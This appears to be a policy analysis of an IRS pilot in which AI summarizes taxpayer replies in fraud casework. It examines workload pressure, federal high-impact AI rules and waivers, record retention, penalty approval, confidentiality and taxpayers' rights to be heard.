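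But this works only if the IRS lets employees spend some of the saved time on each case. Suppose an employee now spends 40 minutes on a case gathering and reading papers and 20 deciding, so she finishes eight cases in an eight-hour day. If the tool cuts the 40 minutes to ten, she could finish 16 and still have 20 minutes to decide each one, but she would no longer have read the papers herself. If she spent 15 of the 30 saved minutes reading the taxpayer's own pages, she could still finish ten or eleven cases a day.

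There is considerable pressure to choose the 16. Clifford wants the tool to speed up casework, and *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) describes similar plans for the wider agency. It also reports that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people this year but that its headcount had barely changed after the earlier cuts. Federal News Network's *Amid staffing cuts, IRS sees overtime hours spike* reports that frontline employees in Clifford's division, Taxpayer Services, worked 87% of the overtime hours TIGTA examined, mostly answering phones and processing returns.

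### Targets, ratings and the union

The IRS does not appear to have published a target for fraud cases per hour, but it does monitor employees' speed. According to the IRS guide for the fraud-screening branch, managers review lists of aging cases every week and the efficiency of employees who work on paper cases, including identity checks, every quarter. Quality checks provide some balance, since managers must also review the quality of each employee's work at least twice a month, partly to make sure that it protects taxpayers' rights.

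Federal regulations limit how the IRS can use production numbers. A manager may ask employees to meet a goal, such as the IRS manual's example of cutting their average time per case from 12 hours to ten. But if their work involves judgment about enforcement, the manager may not rate them on whether they meet it. This should protect an employee who spends an extra 15 minutes on Marcus's bank statements.

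The protection has gaps, though. The IRS can consider production numbers when it rates supervisors, who may then pass the pressure on to their employees. The manual also lists the time a case takes to complete as a measure of both quantity and quality, and managers can use quality measures to rate anyone. And the rule covers only work that involves judgment, so if the tool turned a job into approving finished files, the IRS might argue that the rule no longer applied.

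The IRS already rates lower-graded employees who process returns partly on documents per hour, according to its *Measured Employees Performance System (MEPS) for Managers* (2025). The agency bases the standard on the median rate from the same quarter of the previous year. There is no sign that this system covers fraud casework. If the IRS adopted something like it for AI-prepared files, the standard would rise as the tool made employees faster, and those who opened the original pages would fall behind those who didn't.

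Performance ratings are already contentious at the IRS. In October, an IRS division warned employees against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they receive lower ratings this year, according to *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026). In an August letter to the IRS, Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees it, complained that the agency had changed how it evaluates performance in "unfair and arbitrary ways" (House Ways and Means Democrats, 2026).

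Neal linked those changes to the IRS's decision to end its contract with the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), which represents many IRS employees. NTEU's *Purported Termination of Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026) argued that the IRS could not lawfully end the contract. Employees may be less willing to take longer over a case, or to reject the tool's work, if they cannot count on the union to help them contest a poor rating.

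NTEU does not seem to have commented publicly on the pilot. IFPTE Local 777, which represents other federal employees, accepts responsible uses of AI but insists that AI "must augment human judgment, not replace it" (*2026 Legislative Priority*, 2026). Clifford has said much the same, so any dispute with employees over the pilot is more likely to be about workloads and ratings than about whether a person should make the decision.

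## High-impact AI and the rules that apply to the pilot

How much an employee relies on the tool also determines which federal rules apply to it. If the tool's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on taxpayers, the tool counts as high-impact AI, and the IRS has to test it, assess its effects and give people a way to challenge the result. The IRS has far fewer requirements to meet if the tool isn't high-impact.

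The rules come from two documents. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and covers nearly all federal agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, though Brookings, a think tank, saw more continuity than change. The IRS issued the second, chapter 10.24.1 of the Internal Revenue Manual, in February 2026 to apply the memorandum to its own work. The chapter adds a few rules and names the officials who decide.

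### What counts as a principal basis

OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
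- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

Refusing someone a $6,000 refund is clearly a material decision, but the list does not mention taxes or refunds. The Earned Income Tax Credit fits easily under "other programs". An ordinary refund is harder to place because it returns the taxpayer's own money. Still, the IRS presumes AI that influences audits is high-impact, which strongly suggests that the definition covers tax decisions.

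It is harder to tell what counts as "a principal basis", which neither document defines. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several, so the IRS could not avoid the high-impact label just by showing that the employee had also looked at wage records. OMB also says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so Clifford's promise to Bracken that people will make the judgments does not settle whether the tool is high-impact.

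But according to the glossary in the IRS manual, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, if its output does not "actually" serve as a principal basis for the decision. The word "actually" makes the test depend on how employees work as well as on how developers design the tool. One way to apply the test is to imagine that the tool has left out the decisive page. The decision rests on other evidence if the employee would probably find that page before deciding, and on the tool's output if she would not.

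### Uses that officials must presume to be high-impact

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies should presume to be high-impact. The one closest to the pilot covers requests for critical federal services, processes and benefits, including the "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". Most of the other categories, such as moving heavy robots or controlling traffic, are unrelated to the pilot.

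The tool is arguably part of detecting fraud, although Clifford put it after detection and the IRS could therefore argue that it detects nothing. A flag is only a suspicion, and about half of the identity theft flags fall on legitimate returns. The IRS finds out which returns are false partly through casework, and the tool prepares the evidence for that work. The same category covers the "adjudication" of requests for benefits, which fairly describes deciding whether someone qualifies for the Earned Income Tax Credit.

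The IRS added a category for AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer will face an audit or which parts of a return the audit will cover. An audit by mail begins before the taxpayer replies, so the tool cannot influence whether it happens, but it could influence what the audit covers. For example, a taxpayer might send a lease to prove that her daughter lives with her. If the summary mentions that the lease also names a husband, although she filed as unmarried, the examiner may also look into her filing status. "Informs or influences" is a much lower standard than "principal basis", and almost any summary could meet it.

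Two other categories could become relevant. One is translation that directly informs an agency's decision, which would apply if a taxpayer replied in Spanish and the tool summarized the letter in English. The other is managing federal employees' performance. The IRS would come close to this category if it used the tool's records of how fast employees decide cases to rate them.

OMB applies its presumption only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, this condition makes the presumption nearly useless, because an official has to answer the hardest part of the test before knowing whether the presumption applies. The IRS left the condition out of its own list, so a tool can fall into a category because of what people use it for, and an official who thinks the tool is not high-impact has to explain why in writing.

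The IRS version still has a gap because the same official decides whether the tool falls into a presumed category. An official who concluded that reading replies is not fraud detection would have to record that the tool is not high-impact. The independent review described in the manual would not cover that decision, since it applies only to tools already placed in a presumed category.

### Applying the test to three designs

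Clifford's remarks leave the design open, including whether employees will see the taxpayer's original pages, and the label could depend on that.

A tool that only sorts documents would attach each reply to its case, put the pages in order and label them. The employee would still read everything, so the decision would rest on the taxpayer's pages, and it would be hard to call the tool's index a principal basis for it. The argument for classifying the tool as high-impact is that a misfiled reply can make it seem that the taxpayer has not answered, and the IRS may remove her return for that reason, an action that then rests on the tool's mistake. OMB recognizes this sort of danger in its description of AI risks, which includes software that performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action". But that passage is about risk in general and is not part of the definition of high-impact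 AI.

A sorting tool is probably not high-impact, as long as an employee checks for misplaced mail before the IRS treats someone as having failed to reply. If the IRS acted automatically whenever the tool found no reply, the tool's finding would be a principal basis for the action.

A tool that summarizes the reply and attaches the original pages is the most difficult case. The IRS could reasonably argue that the employee bases the decision on the pages and uses the summary to navigate them. The glossary seems to allow for tools like this. Officials everywhere read summaries before making decisions, so a broader reading would also cover a lot of ordinary office software, but OMB wants precautions to match the risk.

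But the attached pages only help if employees open them, and the experiments on human oversight give some reason to doubt that they always will. If employees open the originals in 700 of 1,000 cases, they know the other 300 replies only from the tool's summaries. Neither OMB nor the IRS has set the share of such cases at which the whole tool becomes high-impact. The attached pages also do not show records that the tool failed to look up. An employee could read all six of Marcus's pages without learning that his former employer had filed payroll returns.

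The IRS could settle much of this by recording how often employees open the pages, how long they spend on them and how often they reach a conclusion that the summary did not suggest. Until it has those figures, applying the label is safer, because wrongly leaving it off would deny taxpayers protections they should have had, while applying it unnecessarily would mean spending some time and money on extra testing and paperwork. The case for the label would be much stronger if the summary ended with a recommendation, such as keeping the hold on the refund.

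If the employee reads only the summary of the taxpayer's reply, the tool is almost certainly high-impact, because everything she knows about the taxpayer's side comes from it. The summary leaves out most of the taxpayer's letter, which weakens any argument by the IRS that the letter is the real basis for her decision and that the summary merely passes it on, as a scanner would.

The IRS could also point to the employee's other evidence. In some wage checks, the employer's form may be reason enough to stop the refund, whatever the taxpayer wrote. This argument is much weaker in identity checks and audits by mail, where the taxpayer usually has the evidence.

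### What the IRS must do for a high-impact tool

Agencies must apply seven "minimum risk management practices" to high-impact AI. OMB describes these practices in general terms, so some of the explanation below of how they apply to the pilot is inferred.

1. Test the tool before deployment. The tests should reflect real conditions, so the IRS would need to include crooked photographs and handwritten letters. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the IRS has to test it from the outside, for example by giving it cases and examining the results.
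2. Complete an impact assessment. This covers the tool's purpose, its data, its costs, its effects on privacy and rights, and its expected benefit compared with the current process. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool in use. The IRS has to look for harm and for changes in performance. A vendor's new version of a language model could fix old omissions and introduce new ones.
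4. Train the employees who use it. The training has to be specific to the tool, so it could include the kinds of pages that the tool tends to overlook.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. For instance, the tool could send the whole reply to an employee whenever it cannot read one of the pages.
6. Offer remedies. People whom the decision affects should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The IRS may use an appeals process it already has.
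7. Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate. The employees who handle the cases would probably notice a recurring error before anyone else.

Phrases such as "where appropriate" give the IRS a good deal of freedom. It has less freedom in the impact assessment, which must compare the tool with the way employees do the work now. If a high-impact tool does not comply with the practices, the IRS must safely discontinue it unless it has an exemption.

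### Who decides, and who can overrule them

What the IRS calls an accountable agency official, usually an executive or manager who answers for the tool's results, makes the first decision. Clifford could be that official for the pilot, but he has not said so. The AI Assurance Team and the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board can then become involved. The team includes specialists from several parts of the agency, among them lawyers and privacy and security staff. The board serves as the IRS's governing body for certain questions about high-impact AI.

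| Question | Who makes the case | Who reviews it | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool in a presumed category not really high-impact? | Accountable official | AI Assurance Team | The integration board |
| May a high-impact pilot skip some of the seven practices? | Accountable official | AI Assurance Team | The integration board |
| May a deployed high-impact tool skip some of them? | Accountable official | AI Assurance Team and the integration board | Treasury's chief AI officer |

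The IRS's chief data and analytics officer, who co-chairs the board, can also override an official who rejects the high-impact label. The manual does not cover disagreements between that officer and the board. Under OMB's rules, Treasury's chief AI officer can reopen any determination at any time.

An official who wants the tool to succeed has a reason to avoid the high-impact label, but that official also probably understands the work better than anyone on the board and has to answer for the tool if it fails. The arrangement is reasonable if the reviewers see real cases. It offers less protection if they see only the official's description, because whether the tool is high-impact depends on what employees do with the summaries.

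### Pilots and waivers

"Pilot," the word Clifford used, is one of four official stages in the life of an IRS AI tool: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. A tool is in "operational use" once it has reached the pilot or deployed stage and the IRS has put it into service in a way that affects its business. Exploration and research that do not affect IRS business do not count.

If employees are using the tool on live cases, the pilot is in operational use. The accountable official must have approved it, and the IRS must have recorded the official's name and the date of approval. A trial on closed cases probably would not count as operational use, since it would not affect anyone's refund. If developers are still building the tool with money the IRS has set aside for it, the tool is in pre-deployment. The IRS's AI policy also applies at that stage.

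A high-impact pilot does not need to follow all seven practices. OMB exempts pilots on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can choose whether to take part, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency still applies the seven practices where practicable.

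The certification comes from within the IRS. The condition about choice is the hardest to apply to the pilot. A taxpayer whose letter the tool reads may not be "interacting" with it in the ordinary sense, and the IRS could argue that only its employees are. If the condition does cover taxpayers, the IRS could add a checkbox to its letter for people who want an employee to read their reply without the tool. Some fraudsters would tick it too, but that would do little harm because their documents would go through the IRS's current process.

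A waiver is a separate exemption that is harder to get. It can cover a tool the IRS has fully deployed, but only if following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officials facing a long queue of cases might be tempted to use the second reason. Treasury's chief AI officer must personally approve the waiver and confirm every year that it is still valid. Treasury must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary.

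OMB requires agencies to publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, but that requirement does not mention pilot certifications. The IRS has to report those certifications to Treasury. The IRS could therefore certify a high-impact pilot without testing it fully, and the public might not find out.

### Separate rules for generative AI

The tool very likely contains a large language model. If it does, the IRS's rules for generative AI also apply, whether or not the tool is high-impact. The most important of these rules requires "direct human review" of AI output to confirm that the information is true.

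The only way to confirm that a summary is true is to compare it with the taxpayer's pages. Read strictly, the rule forbids showing the employee only the summary unless another person has already checked it, as specialists did in the Home Office's asylum trial. Checking would also take up some of the time the tool saves.

The rule is less effective against omissions. In Thornhill's example, the summary "address documents provided" was true, so a reviewer who checked only whether it was true would approve it. Employees must also review AI content for "accuracy and appropriateness", and a summary that omits the decisive page is arguably inappropriate. The IRS could remove the doubt by requiring the reviewer to confirm that nothing important is missing.

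The IRS seems to have written these rules mainly for employees who type requests into a chatbot. Under the rules, users are responsible for what they enter and for the accuracy of the output. An agent might read a reply and search IRS records before any employee had opened the case, and the employee would then be responsible for the results of searches she never requested. To review the agent's work properly, she would need to see which records it had searched.

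IRS employees may put taxpayer information only into AI systems approved for it, and each system that the IRS controls must have a way to report problems. The IRS must also follow an executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A case file for Marcus should therefore state that his last pay stub is missing and that a bank deposit appears to fill the gap.

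### How well the IRS has followed the rules

TIGTA examined how the IRS handles high-impact AI in a 28 September 2026 report, less than seven weeks before Clifford spoke. According to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), TIGTA found documents describing testing procedures for only one of five AI uses and no testing documentation for the other four.

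They may still have been tested. Managers in the IRS's research and analytics division told TIGTA that they had completed checks on the data but had not made it a priority to document or standardize them. Five is also a small number. But without documents, an independent reviewer cannot repeat a test or judge its quality. The division is also under the chief data and analytics officer, whose staff oversee AI across the agency, so the weakness was in the office that should set the standard for the rest of the IRS.

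The IRS told TIGTA that it had since adopted standard procedures for checking data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for high-impact AI already in use "as of November 2026". Cohn (2026) also reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI.

The IRS promised to complete its impact assessments by a date that fell after OMB's deadline. OMB gave agencies until early April 2026 to document that they were following the seven practices, and it requires an impact assessment before deployment. Apparently, the IRS should have either stopped using any high-impact tool that lacked an assessment or obtained a waiver for it. Bracken's article does not mention either. By early December, the IRS did not appear to have announced that the assessments were complete. Its promise also covered only deployed tools, so it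 may not have applied to the pilot.

Staff losses make all of this harder. FedScoop reported that GAO had warned that the IRS needs people to support its AI and oversee individual uses. One official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model for choosing audits because it might have nobody left to conduct them.

### The inventory and what it leaves out

The AI use case inventory should be the easiest place for outsiders to check on the pilot, but the IRS has had trouble keeping it complete. According to Shaw, TIGTA found in November 2024 that the agency was struggling to maintain an accurate list of its AI projects, which then numbered 68. GAO found that the inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, of which 77 were still in development.

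More than a quarter of those 126 entries had no information on how the AI was meant to benefit the agency. If the pilot's entry has the same gap, the IRS could struggle to show later that the tool has been "proven to be successful", as Clifford put it. The inventory also omitted the tools for building criminal cases, even though IRS officials knew about them, which suggests poor communication inside the agency. GAO recommended that the IRS check the quality of the entries and give staff clearer instructions about what to include. The IRS agreed with these and GAO's six other recommendations.

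The pilot is not known to appear in any published inventory. Besides Treasury's list, GAO (2026) published an inventory with details of 57 IRS uses that the agency could make public, but it dates from June 2025, some 17 months before Clifford's remarks. Treasury's list gives few examples of how the IRS applies the high-impact label, at least in information technology, where FedScoop found that only one of 16 IRS uses had it.

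The IRS's internal inventory is a better place to look, but it is not public. The IRS manual generally requires the pilot to be listed there from the pre-deployment stage onward. Staff must enter it as soon as possible after the official approves the project, and no later than the deadline for the annual report. A recent project could therefore still have been missing in November without the IRS breaking the rules.

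The pilot may never appear in the public version, even if the IRS does not withhold it as sensitive. The IRS can report common uses of commercial software together if it has not substantially customized the software and the use is not high-impact. If the IRS decided the pilot was only an ordinary summarizer, taxpayers could lose both the seven practices and a separate public record of the tool.

Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, so Treasury's next list could come out early in 2027. A separate entry for the pilot should show its stage of development and whether the IRS considers it high-impact. If the pilot is presumed to be high-impact but an official has determined that it isn't, OMB's rules also require a public summary of the reasons, as far as the law allows.

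## The taxpayer's right to be heard

Even if the pilot's tool is high-impact, the IRS can meet its duty to offer remedies through its existing appeals process. If the tool summarized a taxpayer's letter badly, she would therefore have the same rights and deadlines as anyone else, whether or not she knew about the summary.

### What the IRS promises about documents

The right to challenge the IRS's position and be heard is one of ten rights in the Taxpayer Bill of Rights. In a June tax tip, the IRS (2026) explained that taxpayers may object and send more documents in response to "formal or proposed actions". The agency promises to consider the documents "promptly and fairly" and to respond if it still disagrees.

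The tool could help with promptness, but fairness depends partly on whether an employee who reads only a summary has considered the documents at all. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence first. The case concerned a formal hearing about prices at stockyards, so it doesn't govern how the IRS handles a letter. But it suggests a sensible standard: a summary is acceptable if whoever prepares it is competent and the decision-maker still weighs the evidence.

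Contestability left open whether an identity hold is a "formal or proposed action". The hold alone looks more like a pause. But the IRS removes the return if the taxpayer fails the identity check, so the letter asking her to confirm her identity comes close to proposing an action. The right to be heard is therefore better read as covering her reply.

### How far courts enforce the right

Congress wrote the ten rights into the tax code in December 2015. *Internal Revenue Code § 7803* requires the Commissioner to ensure that IRS employees know and follow taxpayer rights "as afforded by other provisions" of the code. Congress provided no specific remedy for violations, as *Giving Taxpayer Rights a Seat at the Table* (2019) notes.

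Courts have mostly treated the Taxpayer Bill of Rights as a guide to rights that other laws create. In *Facebook, Inc. v. IRS*, Facebook argued that it was entitled under the list to go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals after the IRS said the company had undervalued intangible property by about $7 billion. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in 2018. Procedurally Taxing's *Facebook Loses Challenge in District Court* reports that the judge found the law puts a duty on the Commissioner but did not give Facebook a right to an appeal. The Tax Court, which specializes in disputes with the IRS, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Procedurally Taxing's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights Does Not Confer Tax Court with Jurisdiction* quotes its ruling that the section "does not confer any new rights on taxpayers".

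The facts of *Moya v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), a U.S. Tax Court case, are closer to fraud casework. Maria Moya, a college professor, moved from Nevada to California during an audit and asked the IRS to transfer it there. By her account, the agency gave her contradictory answers or none, and its Las Vegas office continued the audit without meeting her. The IRS billed her for about $27,000 in additional tax for three tax years. In court, Moya declined to defend her deductions and argued only that the IRS had violated her rights. The judge upheld the tax and wrote that the result would be the same even if her account was true.

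The court considered only an earlier list that the IRS had adopted on its own, because the agency had sent Moya its notice before the 2015 law. *Rights, Remedies, and Justice* (Greenstein, 2019) argues that taxpayers can enforce the statutory list through an implied right to sue, and that courts should fit the remedy to each case. On that view, a taxpayer could sue because nobody had read her lease, though the rulings so far suggest that courts would not allow it.

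Taxpayers may have more success with section 7803(e), a narrower 2019 law on access to Appeals. Abbott Laboratories, a health care company, is asking the Tax Court to enforce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the company in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Abbott Laboratories v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, as did the Center for Taxpayer Rights in a separate filing, according to the Center's law firm, Barnes & Thornburg (2026). No ruling seems to have been issued by early December. A win for Abbott would help people reach Appeals, but it would not establish a right to have an employee read every page.

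### Who reviews each kind of case

In practice, the right to be heard is only as strong as the specific remedies elsewhere in the tax code, which differ considerably between types of fraud case.

| What the IRS does | Who can review it | Time limit | Where the review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an identity hold in place | The IRS itself, with help from the Taxpayer Advocate | No short deadline that the taxpayer can enforce | The existing case and anything new she sends |
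| Refuses a refund | Usually Appeals, then a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims | Generally two years to sue after the IRS mails its refusal | Appeals starts from the file, a court starts afresh |
| Proposes more tax after an audit by mail | Usually Appeals, then the Tax Court | 90 days to petition the court, or 150 if the IRS sent the notice abroad | Appeals starts from the file, the court starts afresh |

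Taxpayers with an identity hold are in the weakest position. They do not appear to have a formal appeal, so they have to persuade the agency that is holding their refunds. They can ask the Taxpayer Advocate to intervene. The Advocate can order the IRS to act in cases of significant hardship, which under the tax code include a delay of more than 30 days in fixing an account problem.

The taxpayer can also sue, at least in theory. An original return that asks for a refund generally counts as a claim, and section 6532 of the tax code allows a suit once six months have passed without a decision. But if the IRS has already removed the return because it believed an identity thief filed it, the government may dispute that she ever made a claim.

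The Tax Court generally cannot hear cases from people who only want a refund. In *Expand the U.S. Tax Court's Jurisdiction to Hear Refund Cases* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service asks Congress to change this. The Tax Court would usually be the most convenient place to challenge a refused refund, because its judges know tax law, taxpayers don't have to pay first, and people can represent themselves more easily there than in other federal courts.

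This limit could affect Marcus, the invented taxpayer whose former employer never reported his wages. The Tax Court hears disputes over a "deficiency", meaning tax owed beyond what the return shows. Withholding is a payment toward the tax, so the IRS could refuse to credit the $2,400 that Hillside withheld without creating a deficiency. Marcus might then have to sue in another federal court for a refund of about $2,100, which could easily be less than the cost of a lawyer. A denied Earned Income Tax Credit does count toward a deficiency, so a family that loses the credit in an audit by mail can go to the Tax Court.

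If the IRS changes a tax return because of what it considers a math or clerical error, the taxpayer has 60 days to object. The IRS says that if it still disagrees after the objection, it sends a notice that the taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court before paying.

The 90 days for a Tax Court petition run from when the IRS mails its notice, not when the taxpayer receives it. In *Maniktala v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), a couple received a notice almost four months after their deadline had passed. They filed ten days later, and the Tax Court dismissed the case as late. The Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal in August, ruling that the Tax Court can extend the deadline when fairness requires it. Three other appeals courts agree and two have ruled the opposite, so the chances of a taxpayer who files late depend partly on where she lives.

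A taxpayer is most likely to discover an omission at the Appeals stage. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §7803*, people with adjusted gross income of up to $400,000 may see the nonprivileged parts of their case file at least ten days before a conference. An IRS memo to Appeals staff excludes documents that the taxpayer sent in, but she already knows what those contain. The tool's summary is more useful to her because, if it is in the file, she can compare it with her own letter and see what is missing.

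Appeals and the Taxpayer Advocate are also two of the three offices due to receive Salesforce's software for summarizing cases. If a taxpayer asks for a review, AI could therefore summarize the case a second time, so it is important that staff in these offices also read the original pages.

### Why a court may never ask about the summary

In a deficiency case or a refund suit, the judge uses the evidence both sides bring to court to decide what the taxpayer owes. Since 1974 the Tax Court has generally refused to "look behind" an IRS notice to examine how the agency reached its decision.

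This helps a taxpayer whose employer's letter the tool left out of a summary. She usually has the burden of proof, but she can give the letter directly to the judge. But the judge has no reason to ask what the tool omitted. Even if the taxpayer wins, the decision may not mention the tool, and the IRS may never connect her case with fifty others in which the tool left out the same kind of page.

The exception for misconduct is narrow. In a 1972 case that the U.S. Tax Court discussed in *Moya*, the IRS had relied on evidence from an unconstitutional search, which is far more serious than overlooking a lease. The judges excluded the evidence and made the agency produce other support for its position, but they did not cancel the notice.

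The omission still delays a resolution for the taxpayer. Moya's notice was dated February 2015, her trial was in December 2017, and the decision came in April 2019. Many cases settle much sooner, but even a few months is a long time for someone who needs a refund to pay rent. The IRS pays interest on many late refunds, but interest paid later doesn't prevent an eviction. People who can't face a lawsuit, or who don't know that a page went missing, don't benefit from the court's fresh review.

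A taxpayer who wins her case may ask the government to pay her legal costs, but the government can refuse if its position was substantially justified. Proof that the IRS had the decisive document all along would help her answer that defense.

### How long the records last

The IRS may not keep such proof. Its manual sets different retention periods for different AI records, and most of those records describe the system rather than any one taxpayer's case.

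| Record | How long the IRS keeps it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt logs | One year | What the model received and what it did with it |
| Test logs | Until new ones replace them | How well a version of the tool performed |
| Documentation of the AI use | Its life plus three years | The tool's purpose and design |
| Incident logs | The life of the system | Faults that people reported |

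The one-year retention period for prompt logs is shorter than the time a taxpayer has to sue for a refund. Under section 6532, she generally has two years from the date the IRS sends notice, by registered or certified mail, that it has disallowed her claim. Suppose the tool summarizes a reply on 1 February 2027 and the IRS mails the notice on 1 March. The agency could delete the log on 1 February 2028, 13 months before the time to sue runs out. A lawsuit would generally oblige the government to preserve relevant evidence, but that would not help if the log had already been deleted.

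The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) tells agencies that AI output is likely to be a federal record if they save it in their systems and use it for official business. They must then keep it for as long as they would keep the same kind of document written by a person. If an IRS employee uses an AI summary to decide a refund, the summary seems to belong in the taxpayer's case file, which the IRS would normally keep for more than a year.

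The IRS could argue that it may delete the summary sooner. National Archives guidance lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create the next one. If an employee reads the summary and writes a two-line decision, the IRS could call the decision the real record and the summary a step toward it. But the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which contains this rule, is for records that "do not document significant decisions or actions". Refusing someone's refund is a significant action, and the summary may be the only evidence of what the employee knew when she refused it.

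The same objection applies to the prompt logs, because the IRS bases its one-year period on that schedule. The schedule suits the log of an employee asking a chatbot to shorten an email, but is less suitable when an agent has searched tax records and chosen the evidence for a decision.

If the IRS kept the summary but not the log, an auditor could see that the employer's letter was missing but might not be able to find out why. The scanner could have skipped the page, the model could have failed to read it, or the model could have read it and left it out, and each fault needs a different repair. Rerunning the case might not settle the question, because the guidance does not require agencies to preserve ordinary commercial AI software as a record, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then.

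The IRS could avoid most of this loss by storing the summary, a list of the pages and records the tool used, and the model version in the case file. In a comparable example from the National Archives' guidance, an agency decides to keep AI prompts in the files of people who have requested government documents, in case it later has to explain its search.

### Penalties and the supervisor's signature

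Courts pay much closer attention to the IRS's internal procedure when it imposes a penalty. Section 6751(b) of the tax code, enacted in 1998, generally requires a supervisor to approve a penalty in writing. Congress wanted to stop employees from using the threat of penalties as a bargaining chip. If the IRS cannot show that it obtained approval, the taxpayer may escape the penalty even if she deserved it. In one case, the IRS asked the U.S. Tax Court to rule before trial that it had complied.

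The law exempts some common penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the leading case on automatic penalties, IRS software had applied a 20% penalty for a large understatement of tax without an examiner's involvement, and the Tax Court ruled that the agency did not need a supervisor's signature. Treasury regulations from December 2024 take a similar approach. They also end the exemption if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the response.

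Clifford's tool is meant to process responses, and he has promised that a person will make the judgment, so an AI-built case that includes a penalty should normally need a signature. The requirement is harder to apply if the tool proposes the penalty and an employee accepts it without opening the reply. The IRS could argue that software had calculated the penalty and that no employee had really considered the response, but it would then be admitting that a person had not made the judgment.

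The type of penalty also matters. It mostly takes arithmetic to decide whether an individual's understatement is large enough for the penalty in *Walquist*, since it usually has to exceed the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. Negligence, however, depends on whether the taxpayer took reasonable care. A language model that suggests a negligence penalty because a letter sounds evasive is judging the taxpayer's conduct, which is hard to describe as automatic calculation. The IRS manual also forbids using generative AI for binding determinations on taxpayer rights "without proper oversight".

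A supervisor's signature gives the taxpayer limited protection if the supervisor reads the same summary as the employee, because both can approve a penalty without seeing the page that explains the taxpayer's mistake.

### Confidentiality when a vendor's model reads the documents

Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential. Return information includes nearly everything the IRS receives or prepares about a person's taxes, so it covers Marcus's letter, his bank statements and the tool's summary of them. Unlawful disclosure can lead to prosecution and a suit for damages.

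The IRS can legally use a vendor's model, because Section 6103(n) allows it to share return information with contractors as far as necessary for services such as processing documents or maintaining equipment. The IRS would have to limit what the vendor receives and bind the vendor to the confidentiality rules. Running the model on computers the agency controls would make this easier than sending each letter to the vendor's servers. Under the agency's policy, a system that contains personal information also needs a privacy and civil liberties assessment, and project teams are to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

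A vendor would probably like to use thousands of real letters to train the model it sells to other customers, but that is difficult to justify as necessary for tax administration. Removing names might not be enough, because *Internal Revenue Code § 6103* excludes data from the definition of return information only if nobody can use them to identify a particular taxpayer, "directly or indirectly". A letter about a dental practice that a larger company bought in June 2025 could identify Marcus to anyone who knew the business.

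Confidentiality is also the best argument for deleting prompt logs after a year. A full log may contain a copy of everything the taxpayer sent, and each extra copy could be stolen. The IRS could reduce the risk by logging page numbers and the searches the tool ran, and linking to the original scans instead of copying them.

### Whether the IRS must tell taxpayers

The IRS manual does not appear to require the agency to tell a taxpayer that AI read her reply. The manual does require employees who create content with generative AI to be open about it and to disclose it "as appropriate". That rule might cover a letter that AI drafted, but it less clearly covers an internal summary that the taxpayer never sees. The manual also sets a general principle of openness toward "appropriate stakeholders, including Congress and the public", which the IRS could satisfy with an entry in its AI inventory.

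The right to be informed, another of the ten taxpayer rights, may offer more protection. Under this right, as the U.S. Tax Court quotes it from an IRS publication, taxpayers should receive "clear explanations of the outcomes" of decisions about their accounts. A notice that a taxpayer's response "did not resolve the concern" hardly explains anything, whether a person or a model read the response. But this right is as weak in court as the right to be heard.

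If the IRS disclosed its use of AI in a sentence, a taxpayer would at least know to ask for the summary, but people would probably soon ignore the sentence if it appeared on every IRS letter. A list of the documents that the IRS received and considered would be more useful. A taxpayer who saw that her employer's letter was missing from the list could send it again the same day. The list would reveal little to fraudsters, who already know what they sent.

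## What a successful pilot would have to show

Clifford told Bracken that the IRS will extend the tool to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful", but he did not define success. The IRS should define it before seeing the results, because it has lost so many employees that almost any time saved could look like a success. GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not explain how the AI was meant to help.

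### Fewer employees and an "AI-first IRS"

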